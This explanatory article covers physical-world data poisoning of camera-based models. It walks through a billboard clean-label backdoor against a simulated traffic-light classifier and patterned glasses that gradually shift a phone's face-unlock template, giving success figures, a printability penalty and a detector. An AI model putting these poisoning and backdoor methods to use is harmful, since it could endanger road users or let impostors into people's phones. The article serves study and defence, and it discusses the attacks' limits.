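# Physical-world data poisoning of edge cameras: blur, occlusion and misleading patterns

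## How camera frames become training data, and how an attacker can corrupt them

Physical-world data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through the scenes its cameras record. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves. Most research on it assumes an attacker who can edit stored files, but the physical version needs no digital access. The attacker smears or blocks a lens, leaves an object in view or puts a misleading pattern in the scene, and the camera turns the result into data. The targets are edge devices, meaning phones, drones, cars and security cameras that run a model on their own hardware.

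Such devices are spreading. Amazon plans to bring drone delivery to nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026), and its rivals Wing and Zipline also fly drones with cameras over people's homes. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists levels of access to a model, ranging from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where a device collects data. According to the catalogue's entry for this last technique, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access*, an attacker who alters data during collection can carry out modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. How well these attacks work depends a good deal on what happens to a frame between the lens and the model.

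### From light to the model's output

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides the path of an image into four layers. The same general scheme fits a delivery drone hovering near a road junction with a stop sign in view. The path begins in the physical world, where the sign reflects light. The camera records a higher value for a point when more photons arrive from it, so a shadow or a low sun alters the frame before any electronics are involved.

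In the sensor layer, a lens directs light onto a grid of light-sensitive elements. Some lenses have a fixed focus, and others move to adjust it. The elements do not distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four has one red, one blue and two green filters. A circuit then converts the measurements into numbers. Many sensors read the grid line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so a flickering light can leave stripes across a frame.

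In the data preparation layer, the image signal processor fills in the two missing colours at every pixel, a step called demosaicing, and usually reduces the number of brightness levels. It may also correct colour, remove noise, scale or crop the image, and compress it with some loss of detail. The finished frame passes to the application layer, where the model returns an output such as "stop sign". Software often also uses the frame to set the exposure for later ones, so a bright lamp beside the sign could darken the sign in those later frames.

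All this processing makes an attack harder. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks aimed at individual camera types, which is possible because cameras differ enough from one another. A pattern's success on one camera is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on another. The paper notes that earlier work on printed patterns assumed that optics, sensor and processor would pass a pattern on intact. Distance, angle and lighting add further distortion, according to *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022). That paper classes attacks as physical if they act before the camera forms its image, such as a patch on the stop sign or a transparent film over the lens, and as digital if they act afterwards, such as a change to pixel values in the captured frame. Few of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed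 dealt with the processing in between.

### What happens to the frame afterwards

After the model produces its output, the device may discard the frame, store it or learn from it. Most devices probably discard most frames. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* states that the company's cars process camera data on board by default and share recordings for "fleet learning" only if the owner consents. Those clips are several megabytes each and come only from limited scenarios, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*.

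It is harder to tell whether footage from delivery drones becomes training data. Under Zipline's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may collect imagery of delivery areas and review visual data from deliveries to improve its services, but the policy's list of purposes mentions training only for large language models. Elsewhere, Zipline describes storing flight data on cloud servers and blurring people in images. Wing's *Service Terms & Conditions* describe low-resolution overhead images and a general right to use collected data to maintain and improve services. These documents don't establish whether either company uses delivery footage to retrain navigation models, and an outside attacker usually wouldn't know either.

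### Four routes into learning

A phone's face template is the stored numerical record of a person's face against which the phone compares new images. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID computes a mathematical representation from each capture and immediately discards the image. After a successful match, it may use the new representation for a finite number of further matches if the quality is good enough. After a failed match that came close, it adds a new representation only if the user enters the passcode straight away, and this addition also expires. Apple describes a similar mechanism in its Vision Pro headset, which updates the enrolled eye template after each successful authentication. These updates change the stored reference, whereas Apple trained Face ID's matching networks beforehand, on over a billion images. To corrupt a template, an attacker needs captures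 that already match or nearly match it, and after a near match somebody must also enter the passcode.

**Online learning on the device.** Online learning means updating a model continually from new data while it is in use, and on-device learning means training the model on the edge device itself. In *Training on the Fly*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2024) showed that a palm-sized drone has enough computing power for a short burst of on-device training. Their drone follows a person, and its network estimates the person's position from small greyscale frames. The drone stores 512 of its own images and trains on the set five times, which takes about half a second on the newer of the two chips tested. No human labels the images. The method relies mainly on consistency between frames. The drone estimates how it moved between two frames, so its estimates of the person's relative position should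 shift to match, and training reduces any disagreement.

In real flights in an unfamiliar setting, the original network failed to follow the user, while the versions with self-supervised training completed 92 to 100% of the path. An earlier study, *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (2024), also set aside the first part of the mission for this kind of training. Neither study involved an attacker, but they show that frames can change a drone's model during a single flight without anyone looking at them. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model to the unlabelled inputs it receives, lets frames change a model in a similar way.

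**Federated learning.** Here many devices train a shared model while their raw data stay on them. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure. A server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains its copy on local data and returns the new parameters, and the server combines them, most simply as a weighted average:

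θ_shared = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where θᵢ stands for the parameters from device *i* and wᵢ for its weight. Then the next round begins. If ten drones count equally and one has trained on frames from a covered lens, its change enters the shared model at a tenth of its strength in that round. The server receives parameters and never the pictures, so nobody there can notice the covered lens by looking.

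The attacker has to overcome dilution and also sustain the attack. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of edge AI security by Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, reports that a federated model can recover once data poisoning stops, so corrupted devices have to take part throughout training or at least in its later stages. Someone with access to one drone for an afternoon would struggle to do that. An object placed where many drones pass every day would appear in footage from more of them, over a longer period.

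Published success rates don't establish how well physical attacks on cameras would work, because the attackers in those studies usually start with more power. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) identifies access to the training data held on the devices as the baseline assumption of such attacks. Standard federated learning also assumes that each device's data is fixed in advance, which *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls unrealistic. Devices that keep training on a stream of new data tend to lose what they learned earlier, so corrupted frames could presumably displace what a device learned from clean ones, and later clean frames could undo the corruption.

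**Upload and retraining.** A company can also collect frames centrally, label them, train a new model and send it to its devices. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the company uses fleet-learning recordings from a vehicle's external cameras to learn how to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic-light positions. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) explains that the company's own test cars also send images and video to its servers to help develop and train detection systems. On this route, a corrupted frame has to get through selection and labelling, and a very large number of ordinary frames then dilute its influence. If it does affect the new model, the effect reaches every device that receives that model.

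Wingarz and colleagues describe central training followed by further training at the edge on private data, so a single device may be open to corruption through more than one route.

### The basic attacks, with one stop sign

Suppose the drone's model has to recognise road signs, perhaps to keep parcels away from junctions. In an evasion attack, someone misleads the trained model with a crafted input, without changing the model. Stickers on a stop sign might make the model output "speed limit", but the output would be correct again once the stickers were removed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes an attack of this kind on real road signs in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

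Poisoning happens during training. An attacker has poisoned a model if altered frames of stop signs go into its training set and the model then misses unaltered stop signs.

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A physical trigger is a real object or mark in front of the camera. For example, if the trigger is a yellow square, the poisoned model recognises plain stop signs correctly but outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square on it. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. An attacker working in the street must therefore at least get the square into frames that the model learns from and then, perhaps months later, put a square on the sign they want misread.

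Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker makes labels wrong. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also mislabels some of the images, for instance by labeling pictures of stop signs with yellow squares as "speed limit". BadNets, the 2017 study that introduced backdoor poisoning, used this method. In clean-label poisoning, every training image keeps its correct label. For example, the squares might be on real speed-limit signs, which the company labels correctly, and the model may learn to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST, but their assumptions about what an attacker controls are more realistic.

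Physical attackers rarely have access to the labels, which makes poisoning harder for them. A person who labels a frame of a stop sign covered in stickers will most likely enter "stop sign", and training on that pair may make the model harder to fool. Adversarial training, one of the more resilient defences against evasion, works this way, by adding misleading examples to the training data with their correct labels. A pattern that fools a trained model is therefore not necessarily a good poison.

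Automatic labelling changes the position. If the drone's own outputs serve as labels for further training, stickers that cause the output "speed limit" also produce a wrong label, and the evasion has turned into dirty-label poisoning without anyone touching a file. (For a drone that learns from consistency between frames, the clean and dirty categories fit poorly, since it uses few labels in the ordinary sense.)

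### A smeared lens, with and without learning

The model's output for a frame *x* is f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Suppose a greasy smear on the lens blurs the frame and the drone misses the stop sign. This error may be dangerous, but if the drone then discards the frame, θ doesn't change. Once somebody wipes the lens, the model gives the same output for the next clean frame as it would have given before the smear.

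Now let the drone learn from the blurred frame. A standard training step changes the parameters to

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L measures the error on the training frames, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Wiping the lens restores the image and does nothing to θ_new. If the drone had labelled its blurred stop signs "no sign" and trained on enough of them, it could go on missing signs through a clean lens. This is poisoning.

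The harm depends on the labels, the share of corrupted frames and what the device learns next. Blurred frames with correct labels might even help the model on foggy days. Intent does not affect the training update, so mud thrown up by a passing lorry would change θ in the same way as mud applied by an attacker.

Researchers have already exploited retraining on operating data to attack systems outside computer vision. NIST describes attack detectors for industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector then misses the real attack.

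### Blur, occlusion and misleading patterns

An attacker without digital access can alter a frame in three main ways. Blur spreads the light from each point of the scene over neighbouring pixels, so the edges of the stop sign and its lettering become indistinct. Occlusion hides part of the scene behind an obstacle. A misleading pattern adds something to the scene, such as a printed patch or a projected image, and leaves the rest intact. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* similarly distinguishes printed patterns, disguises and decoys, which disrupt the model, from tools such as laser pointers, which degrade the sensor.

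Crude methods deserve attention because real attackers use them. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing webpages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematically optimised patterns that much of the literature focuses on. These attacks were digital evasion and involved neither poisoning nor cameras.

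The effect on learning depends on whether the altered frames destroy information or teach a false association. If a drone trains on hundreds of frames from a covered lens, it lacks the information it needs and its overall performance may drop. NIST classes a general loss of performance as an availability attack. If the drone instead trains on frames in which a yellow square regularly accompanies "speed limit", it may perform normally until the square appears on a stop sign. This is an integrity attack.

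General degradation is much easier for a defender to notice than a false association. Degradation usually lowers routine accuracy figures, while a false association confined to one object or one trigger can leave them almost unchanged. NIST describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Blur and occlusion are better suited to destroying information, and patterns to teaching false associations, but these roles can overlap. For example, if a smear appears mostly in frames with one label, the model can learn the smear as a trigger.

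### Planting the poison and testing its effect

Papers on "physical" backdoors can differ in whether the researchers planted the poison in front of a camera or by editing files, and in whether they tested its effect on a physical scene or on edited images. The word "physical" in a title doesn't show which of these steps took place in the real world, so readers need to check both in every case.

| How the poison entered training | How the researchers tested it | With the stop sign | What a success establishes |
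|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files | Edited images | Yellow squares pasted into saved frames at both stages | The model can learn the trigger |
| Edited files | Physical scene | Squares pasted into training frames, a real square at the test | A real object can activate the backdoor |
| Physical scene | Edited images | Real squares during data collection, pasted squares at the test | A scene can plant the backdoor |
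| Physical scene | Physical scene | Real squares at both stages | Both halves work in front of a camera |
| No poison | Either | Stickers mislead a finished model | Evasion only |

Even in the fourth row, if the researchers chose the training frames and labels themselves, it is unclear whether those frames would have reached a company's training set, because the company's own selection might have dropped them. Simulator tests also need separate mention, because a simulated camera reproduces only the parts of the image pipeline that its makers built in.

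*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to make a model misclassify one particular object, such as a certain car, from any viewpoint. Although the target is a physical object, the researchers planted the poison by editing files, adding faint pixel changes to a small share of correctly labelled training images. They computed the edits so that training on these images would change the model's parameters in nearly the same way as training on wrongly labelled pictures of the target. An earlier method, Witches' Brew, matched only the direction of that parameter change, and it worked mainly when the test included the viewpoint for which the attacker had prepared. Matching the size of the change as well raised the success rate by 19.49% on average over four models. On a second set of images, with controlled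 changes of background and lighting, the attack succeeded 54.92% of the time, against zero without poisoning.

They also applied digital transformations to their few pictures of the target, hoping to cover views they did not have. It did not help, and they concluded that digital transformations differ fundamentally from physical variation. This is one form of the digital-physical gap, the difference between an attack's effect when someone edits pixels and its effect when a camera photographs a real scene. Their results are relevant to the testing half of the problem, since the target varied much as a real object does. The planting half still required write access to the training images, which a person in the street with a sticker does not have.

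## Billboards that mislead a traffic-light classifier

An attacker who cannot edit a company's training images can still influence what appears in them. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested an attack in which billboards corrupt a network that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The attacker does not touch the lights or the image files, and honest people label every frame correctly. The network was trained on frames that included the billboards, but the whole test took place in a simulator.

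### The bait and the switch

In the scenario, a company has trained its classifier in one town and wants to use it in another, where the lights may look different. Its test cars record frames there, people label them, and the company trains the network further on the labelled frames. Meanwhile, the attacker buys advertising space on electronic billboards near some of the lights. As bait, each billboard in the experiment showed a dog while its light was green, a cat while it was red and a fish while it was yellow. The switch comes once the retrained network is in use, when the attacker changes which picture accompanies which colour. The attack plants a backdoor by clean-label poisoning, with the pictures as triggers.

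Patel and colleagues call the retraining "online learning", but in their experiment they recorded a labelled set of images and then retrained the network on it. This is closer to upload and retraining than to continual updates during use.

The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video-game engine. A simulated car recorded data 60 times a second whenever it was within 35 metres of a traffic light. The first town had 24 lights and supplied 10,400 images of each light colour. The second had 37 lights, and a drive with billboards there supplied 12,400 images of each colour. The simulator logged the state of the nearest light with every frame, so the experiment automatically met the assumption of an honest labeller. The classifier was a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image-recognition network, adapted to give three outputs. To poison nine lights, for example, the researchers took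 frames of those nine from the drive with billboards and frames of the other 28 from a drive without billboards.

### How far accuracy fell

Before retraining, the network classified 99.57% of test frames correctly in the first town but only 65.51% in the second. Retraining on frames without billboards raised its accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even though the test frames contained billboards. The billboard pictures therefore barely affect a network that has not trained on them. The much larger losses after poisoned retraining come from what the network learned, so the attack is more than evasion.

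The researchers then retrained the network with billboards at some or all of the 37 lights and tested it with the pictures switched. They chose the lights at random and repeated the experiment three times.

| Lights with billboards in training | Accuracy, switched billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, switched billboards at all locations | Accuracy, billboards also moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
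| 3 (8%) | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 (14%) | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 (24%) | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 (49%) | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 (100%) | 33.89% | (same lights) | 35% |

Poisoning just three lights lowered the network's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Poisoning 18 lights instead of 9 made little further difference at the poisoned lights, but poisoning all 37 nearly halved the remaining accuracy.

The association also carried over to junctions that had no billboards during training. Patel and colleagues present the 85%, 75%, 73% and 63% as results for new locations, but they label the same figures "all locations" in their graph. The averages therefore probably include the lights poisoned in training, though three such lights out of 37 would hardly change the 85% figure. The choice of picture also mattered little. With other images, poisoning 18 lights cut accuracy from 99.28% to 64%.

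These figures don't show which mistakes the network made. In training, red lights appeared with the cat, green lights with the dog and yellow lights with the fish. In the tested switch, red lights appeared with the fish, green lights with the cat and yellow lights with the dog. The test never paired a red light with the dog, the picture for green, which is probably the most dangerous combination and the one the paper uses to explain the attack. Without a breakdown of the errors, nobody can calculate an attack success rate. The paper also gives no accuracy for the poisoned networks at lights without billboards, so it is unclear whether a company would notice a problem in routine tests.

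The lowest accuracy, 33.89%, is about what guessing among three colours would achieve. But a network that relied only on the billboards would have got nearly every frame wrong, since each switched picture pointed to a wrong colour. So the lights probably still had some influence on the output, unless the billboards were out of view in many frames.

### Why the network learns the billboard

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. Training can give weight to any feature that reduces the training error, without checking whether the colour of the light depends on the billboard next to it.

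A simplified version with two colours shows the difficulty. Let *c* be +1 for a red light and −1 for a green one. Let *p* be +1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 if there is no billboard. Suppose the network outputs "red" when the following score is positive and "green" when it is negative:

s = a·c + b·p

Here *a* is the weight on the light and *b* the weight on the billboard. During the bait, *p* equals *c* at every poisoned light, so s = (a + b)c. The error on these frames depends only on a + b, so a network that uses only the billboard fits them as well as one that uses only the light. After the switch, *p* equals −*c*, so s = (a − b)c, and the output is wrong whenever *b* is larger than *a*. At lights without billboards, *p* is 0, so only a larger *a* can reduce the error. Poisoning all 37 lights leaves none of these, which is likely one reason why it did so much more damage than poisoning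 18.

If the light and the billboard predict the label equally well, which one the classifier relies on depends on which is easier to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this with a ResNet18, the same type of network, on artificial images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the two shapes were equally reliable, the network depended more on the larger one. If the difference in size was big enough, it did so even when the larger shape was less reliable. A billboard usually fills more of the frame than a traffic light, so it may well have had this advantage.

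The strength of the correlation also matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell land birds from water birds in composite images. Accuracy on each network's worst combination of bird and background was 91.9% when the background carried no information about the bird, 73.8% when the two matched in 95% of training images, and 38.4% when they always matched. The last network still reached 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It had learned what the birds looked like, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly found that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the label. The sharp drop between 18 and 37 poisoned lights fits this pattern,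 but the comparison is loose because traffic lights without billboards merely lacked the shortcut, while the exceptions in the bird images contradicted it.

Other clean-label poisoning attacks can also use planted shortcuts. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added faint patterns to correctly labelled image files, with systematic differences between the patterns for each class. Training on these files cut a ResNet18's accuracy on unedited images from 94.69% to 13.54%. The patterns took seconds to generate and required no knowledge of the network. The billboard attack seems not to require it either, since any set of pictures appears to work. But when only 20% of the training images were edited, accuracy stayed at 94%. The billboard attack works with a smaller share of poisoned data because the attacker displays the shortcut again, reversed, when the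 network is in use.

Retraining only the last layers of a network, as developers often do, weakened the attack but did not stop it. Patel and colleagues repeated the attack with 18 poisoned lights and varied how much of the network they retrained. Accuracy at those lights fell to 73.66% when they retrained only the final convolution layer and the linear layers, about 21% of the parameters. It fell to 65.66% when they retrained 42% of the parameters and to 62.41% when they retrained all of them.

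*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) suggests a reason through mathematical analysis. If π is the poisoned fraction of a class, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2) in a model with frozen features and as π^(−1/4) in one that learns new features. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger would have to be ten times as strong in the frozen model but only about three times as strong in the other. The analysis assumes that the poisoned examples are mislabelled, so it supports the billboard result only by analogy.

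### From the simulator to the street

The experiment left out complications that real billboards and cameras would add, such as glare that could wash out a bright screen at dusk or a rolling shutter that could put stripes across it. The simulated training and test frames also came from the same roads and were recorded in the same way, which probably helped the association carry over to the test frames.

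*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple test that added correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses to a face-recognition training set. For four of five pairs of people, sunglasses then never caused the intended misidentification. The sunglasses appeared in at most 10% of one person's training photographs, so they were less strongly correlated with the label than a billboard that matches every colour of its light would be. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because it shows that a network may fail to learn a planted object even when the object was physically present in the photographs.

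Patel and colleagues gave their network camera images that showed both the light and its surroundings, but a driving system may remove most of the surroundings before classifying the light. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 of Baidu's open-source driving software uses a detailed map to estimate where a light should appear in the image. The software searches a region around that point, draws a box around the light and classifies the colour inside the box. A billboard next to the light could fall inside the search region but would mostly lie outside the final box. The software then checks the result against earlier ones and changes any yellow that follows red back to red. That rule would correct a red light misread as yellow, which is the error the fish encouraged. It would not correct a green light misread as red, so the car might still stop for no reason.

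Tests on a real car confirm that fooling one network is much easier than changing a driving decision. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches under real traffic lights to make an already trained model read red as green. This was evasion rather than poisoning, since the patches did not affect training. The patches could mislead a single network, but the car's full system also used map data and combined detections over time. At junctions with several relevant lights, attacking only one did not change the car's decision. At single lights, the attack failed under a bright, clear sky and worked inconsistently under cloud. When it worked, the car sometimes drove on at a red light or stopped past the line. A similar system would apply the same checks to a poisoned classifier, although poisoning might produce steadier errors than a patch does.

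The attacker also has to synchronise every billboard with its light, which requires either a camera pointed at the light or access to the signal controller. Gaining access to the controller would already be a digital intrusion. The simulator matched pictures and colours perfectly, but a slow screen would show the wrong picture for a moment after each change. This would matter most for yellow, which lasts only a few seconds. In the bird experiment, exceptions in 5% of the training images nearly doubled the worst-case accuracy, so modest delays could weaken the poison considerably. The screen itself is less of an obstacle, since *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* describes changing patches on a screen placed away from the target, though these mislead a model that is already trained and do not affect its training.

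As with any backdoor, the attacker must act twice, once while the company collects its training frames and again after it deploys the new network. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because an outsider would rarely know when either happens. The results for new locations help the attacker a little, since the second set of billboards need not stand at the original junctions, but those billboards must still show the trained pictures in time with the lights. The poisoned frames would also be more diluted outside the simulator, where three lights would be a tiny share of a dataset from many cities instead of 8%.

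Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real billboards, lights and cameras, or followed it up directly in a simulator. In 2024, Chen and colleagues still described clean-label poisoning against a physical object as an open problem. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a spurious correlation problem. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known incidents of poisoning against autonomous vehicles.

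More recent research on driving mostly assumes that the attacker can access the data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, lists methods such as injecting, deleting or altering training data and intercepting it during collection. *Mirage* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor for laser-scanner detectors. The attacker inserts poisoned samples into the training set, and a real patch later activates the backdoor. *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, also uses physical triggers, such as patches on the road, but plants the backdoor by altering the recorded driving data that engineers use to tune a car's controllers.

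## Patterned glasses and face unlock on phones

The billboard attack corrupts a network's parameters, but an attacker can instead corrupt the owner's face template on a phone, because some phones keep updating it during normal use. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic) describes an attack by someone who can occasionally hold the phone up to their own face but has no access to its software. The attacker wears a series of glasses with coloured patterns. Each pair brings the network's encoding of the attacker's face close enough to the owner's that the phone accepts it and adds it to the template. Eventually the phone accepts the attacker without glasses, whereas some other backdoors need glasses as the trigger.

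In the experiments, the altered faces became part of the stored template, so the attack is poisoning and not just evasion. However, the researchers drew the glasses onto existing photographs and tested the attack on research software, without a phone or a camera.

### Why phones update face templates

Face recognition usually has two parts, a neural network and a simple classifier. The manufacturer trains the network beforehand to turn an image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, which are similar for images of the same person. When the owner sets up face unlock, the phone stores the features of several captures as the template. At each later attempt, the classifier measures how far the new features are from the template and accepts the face if the distance is below a threshold.

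Setup cannot capture every way a face will look later. Age, lighting, viewing angle, facial hair and accessories change the features, so face unlock might stop working for an owner who grows a beard. Updating the stored template prevents this. A device can ask for a PIN or password before each update, as Windows Hello does, or it can update silently after a successful match, which is more convenient. With silent updates, the classifier's decision serves as the label. If the classifier accepts an impostor, the device adds the impostor's features to the template under the owner's name, which amounts to dirty-label poisoning.

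Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems*, had already shown that an attacker could gradually poison a self-updating template. They attacked a simple system based on principal component analysis, an older statistical method of summarising images. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, extended the attack to several templates per person and other matching methods. Both versions could also lock the owner out. But an owner who can't get in will probably set up face unlock again and erase the poison, so Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to let the attacker in without the owner noticing.

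### Moving the template step by step

Suppose a face has only one feature. The template holds ten samples that average 0, and the phone accepts any face within 1 of the average. The attacker's bare face is at 1.5, so the phone rejects it. The attacker then presents an altered face at exactly 1, which the phone accepts and stores. The average of the eleven samples is now 1/11, or about 0.09, so the next altered face can be at 1.09.

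If every sample lies 1 from the current average towards the attacker, the average after *n* samples is

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + 1/(10 + n)

Over the seven samples, the average moves to 0.09, 0.17, 0.25, 0.32, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.51. After the sixth sample, the attacker is still 1.05 away from it. After the seventh, the distance is 0.99, and the phone accepts the attacker's bare face. A typical image of the owner, at 0, is 0.51 from the new average, so the owner can still unlock the phone.

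The number of accepted samples the attacker needs depends heavily on the acceptance rule. If the phone compared a new face with the nearest stored sample instead of the average, a single altered face at 1 would be enough, because the attacker's face would be 0.5 from it. A stricter acceptance distance of 0.5 would raise the number needed in this example from seven to 68.

A real attacker cannot place samples so precisely. The features have far more dimensions, and the attacker controls only what the camera sees and does not know where the phone's boundary lies.

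### How the glasses produce intermediate faces

Lovisotto and colleagues assumed that the attacker has one photograph of the owner, perhaps from social media, but doesn't know the stored template. In the white-box version, the attacker also has a copy of the recognition network. An optimisation program starts with a pattern that leaves the attacker's features almost unchanged and adjusts the colours to move the features towards those in the owner's photograph. The intermediate patterns supply the series of altered faces. Using data from other people's faces, the attacker estimates which pattern is just close enough for the phone to accept. The software accepted samples chosen this way in 79 to 83% of cases, depending on the network.

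The program also has to avoid patterns that a printer couldn't reproduce. It favours smooth transitions and applies a printability penalty, which Lovisotto and colleagues took from earlier work on patterned glasses:

penalty = Σₚ ∏_q |p − q|

Here *p* runs over the colours in the pattern and *q* over a set of printable colours. For each *p*, the program multiplies together the distances from *p* to every *q*. The product is zero if *p* matches a *q* exactly and generally small if it comes close to one. The penalty makes a pattern more suitable for printing, but it doesn't show that the printed version would work.

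### Success on photographs

The researchers used photographs from VGGFace2, a large face dataset. They set the acceptance thresholds with 100 people, divided another 400 into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 random pairs. Each victim's template started with ten photographs, and every accepted sample joined it permanently. The drawn glasses covered 8.59% of the image on average.

They tested three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, each with three classifiers. The first classifier measured the distance to the template's average, the second measured the distance to its nearest sample, and the third, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), learned a boundary around the owner's samples. An attack succeeded if the classifier accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without glasses.

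| Classifier | Network | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to average | FaceNet | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Distance to average | VGG16 | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| Distance to average | ResNet-50 | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| Distance to nearest sample | FaceNet | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Distance to nearest sample | VGG16 | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| Distance to nearest sample | ResNet-50 | 38% | 95% | 96% |
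| One-class SVM | FaceNet | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| One-class SVM | VGG16 | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| One-class SVM | ResNet-50 | 9% | 54% | 87% |

These counts include injections that the classifier rejected. The nearest-sample rule was by far the weakest, as expected from the one-dimensional example. Giving recent samples more weight also helped the attacker early on. When the classifier used the distance to the average, this weighting raised the attacker's success rate after three injections from 9–20% to 55–86%.

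The owner would have had little reason for suspicion, because the software rejected the owner's photographs about as often as before. In the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, the rejection rate passed 40% after five injections and 90% after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their system starting with a larger template and never discarding old samples.

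The simulation made the attack easier by adding poisoned samples one after another, whereas the owner of a real phone would keep unlocking it in between. If the owner in the one-dimensional example contributed ten genuine samples averaging 0 for every poisoned one, the average would never exceed 0.1.

Success fell sharply in the black-box tests, in which the attacker designed the glasses on one network and used them against another. The success rate after ten injections was around 15%, ranging from 5 to 30% across individual combinations. Most failures came at the start, because the program found no pattern that the unknown network would accept. Even these attackers had some help, because the researchers fitted the method for choosing patterns to the target system.

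Nobody printed the glasses for this attack. The paper cites earlier research in which people fooled face recognition with printed glasses, but notes that poisoning requires finer control over the features than simple impersonation. It suggests optimising over many views of the attacker's face to gain that control. The attacker would also need new glasses for each step, and small errors in colour or position could push a sample outside the acceptance region. The results in the table therefore show that the update rule is exploitable, but they do not measure how often a person wearing printed glasses would succeed.

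### Detecting a template that keeps moving one way

In the one-dimensional example, every poisoned sample lies on the attacker's side of the average, while genuine samples fall on both sides. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector on this difference. For each update it takes the direction *d* from the template's average to the new sample, and it compares consecutive directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

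cos θ = (dᵢ · dᵢ₊₁) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dᵢ₊₁‖)

A value near 1 means that two updates pull the same way. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples.

Genuine changes, such as a new beard that the owner keeps, can also shift the features in a consistent direction. The researchers therefore compared poisoned updates with more than 1.1 million genuine ones, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses poisoned pairs at the same rate as it wrongly flags genuine ones. Across all groups, it was 7.7% for FaceNet, 7.9% for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for VGG16. For genuine glasses and sunglasses alone, it rose to between 11 and 15%, probably because sunglasses were rare in the networks' training data and so shifted the features consistently.

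At that threshold, the detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second injection. By then, the classifier, which used the distance to the average, still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-face images. But on FaceNet the system would also wrongly flag about one in thirteen pairs of genuine updates, which might make it slower to adapt to a new beard.

The detector compares consecutive updates, so it needs at least two, but with the nearest-sample rule a single injection gave the attacker access in 38 to 61% of cases. The poisoned samples in the test also came one right after another. On a phone in daily use, the owner's unlocks would fall between them, so the detector might miss the pattern. The researchers tested the detector only against their original attack, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to vary the direction of each step.

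### When Face ID updates its template

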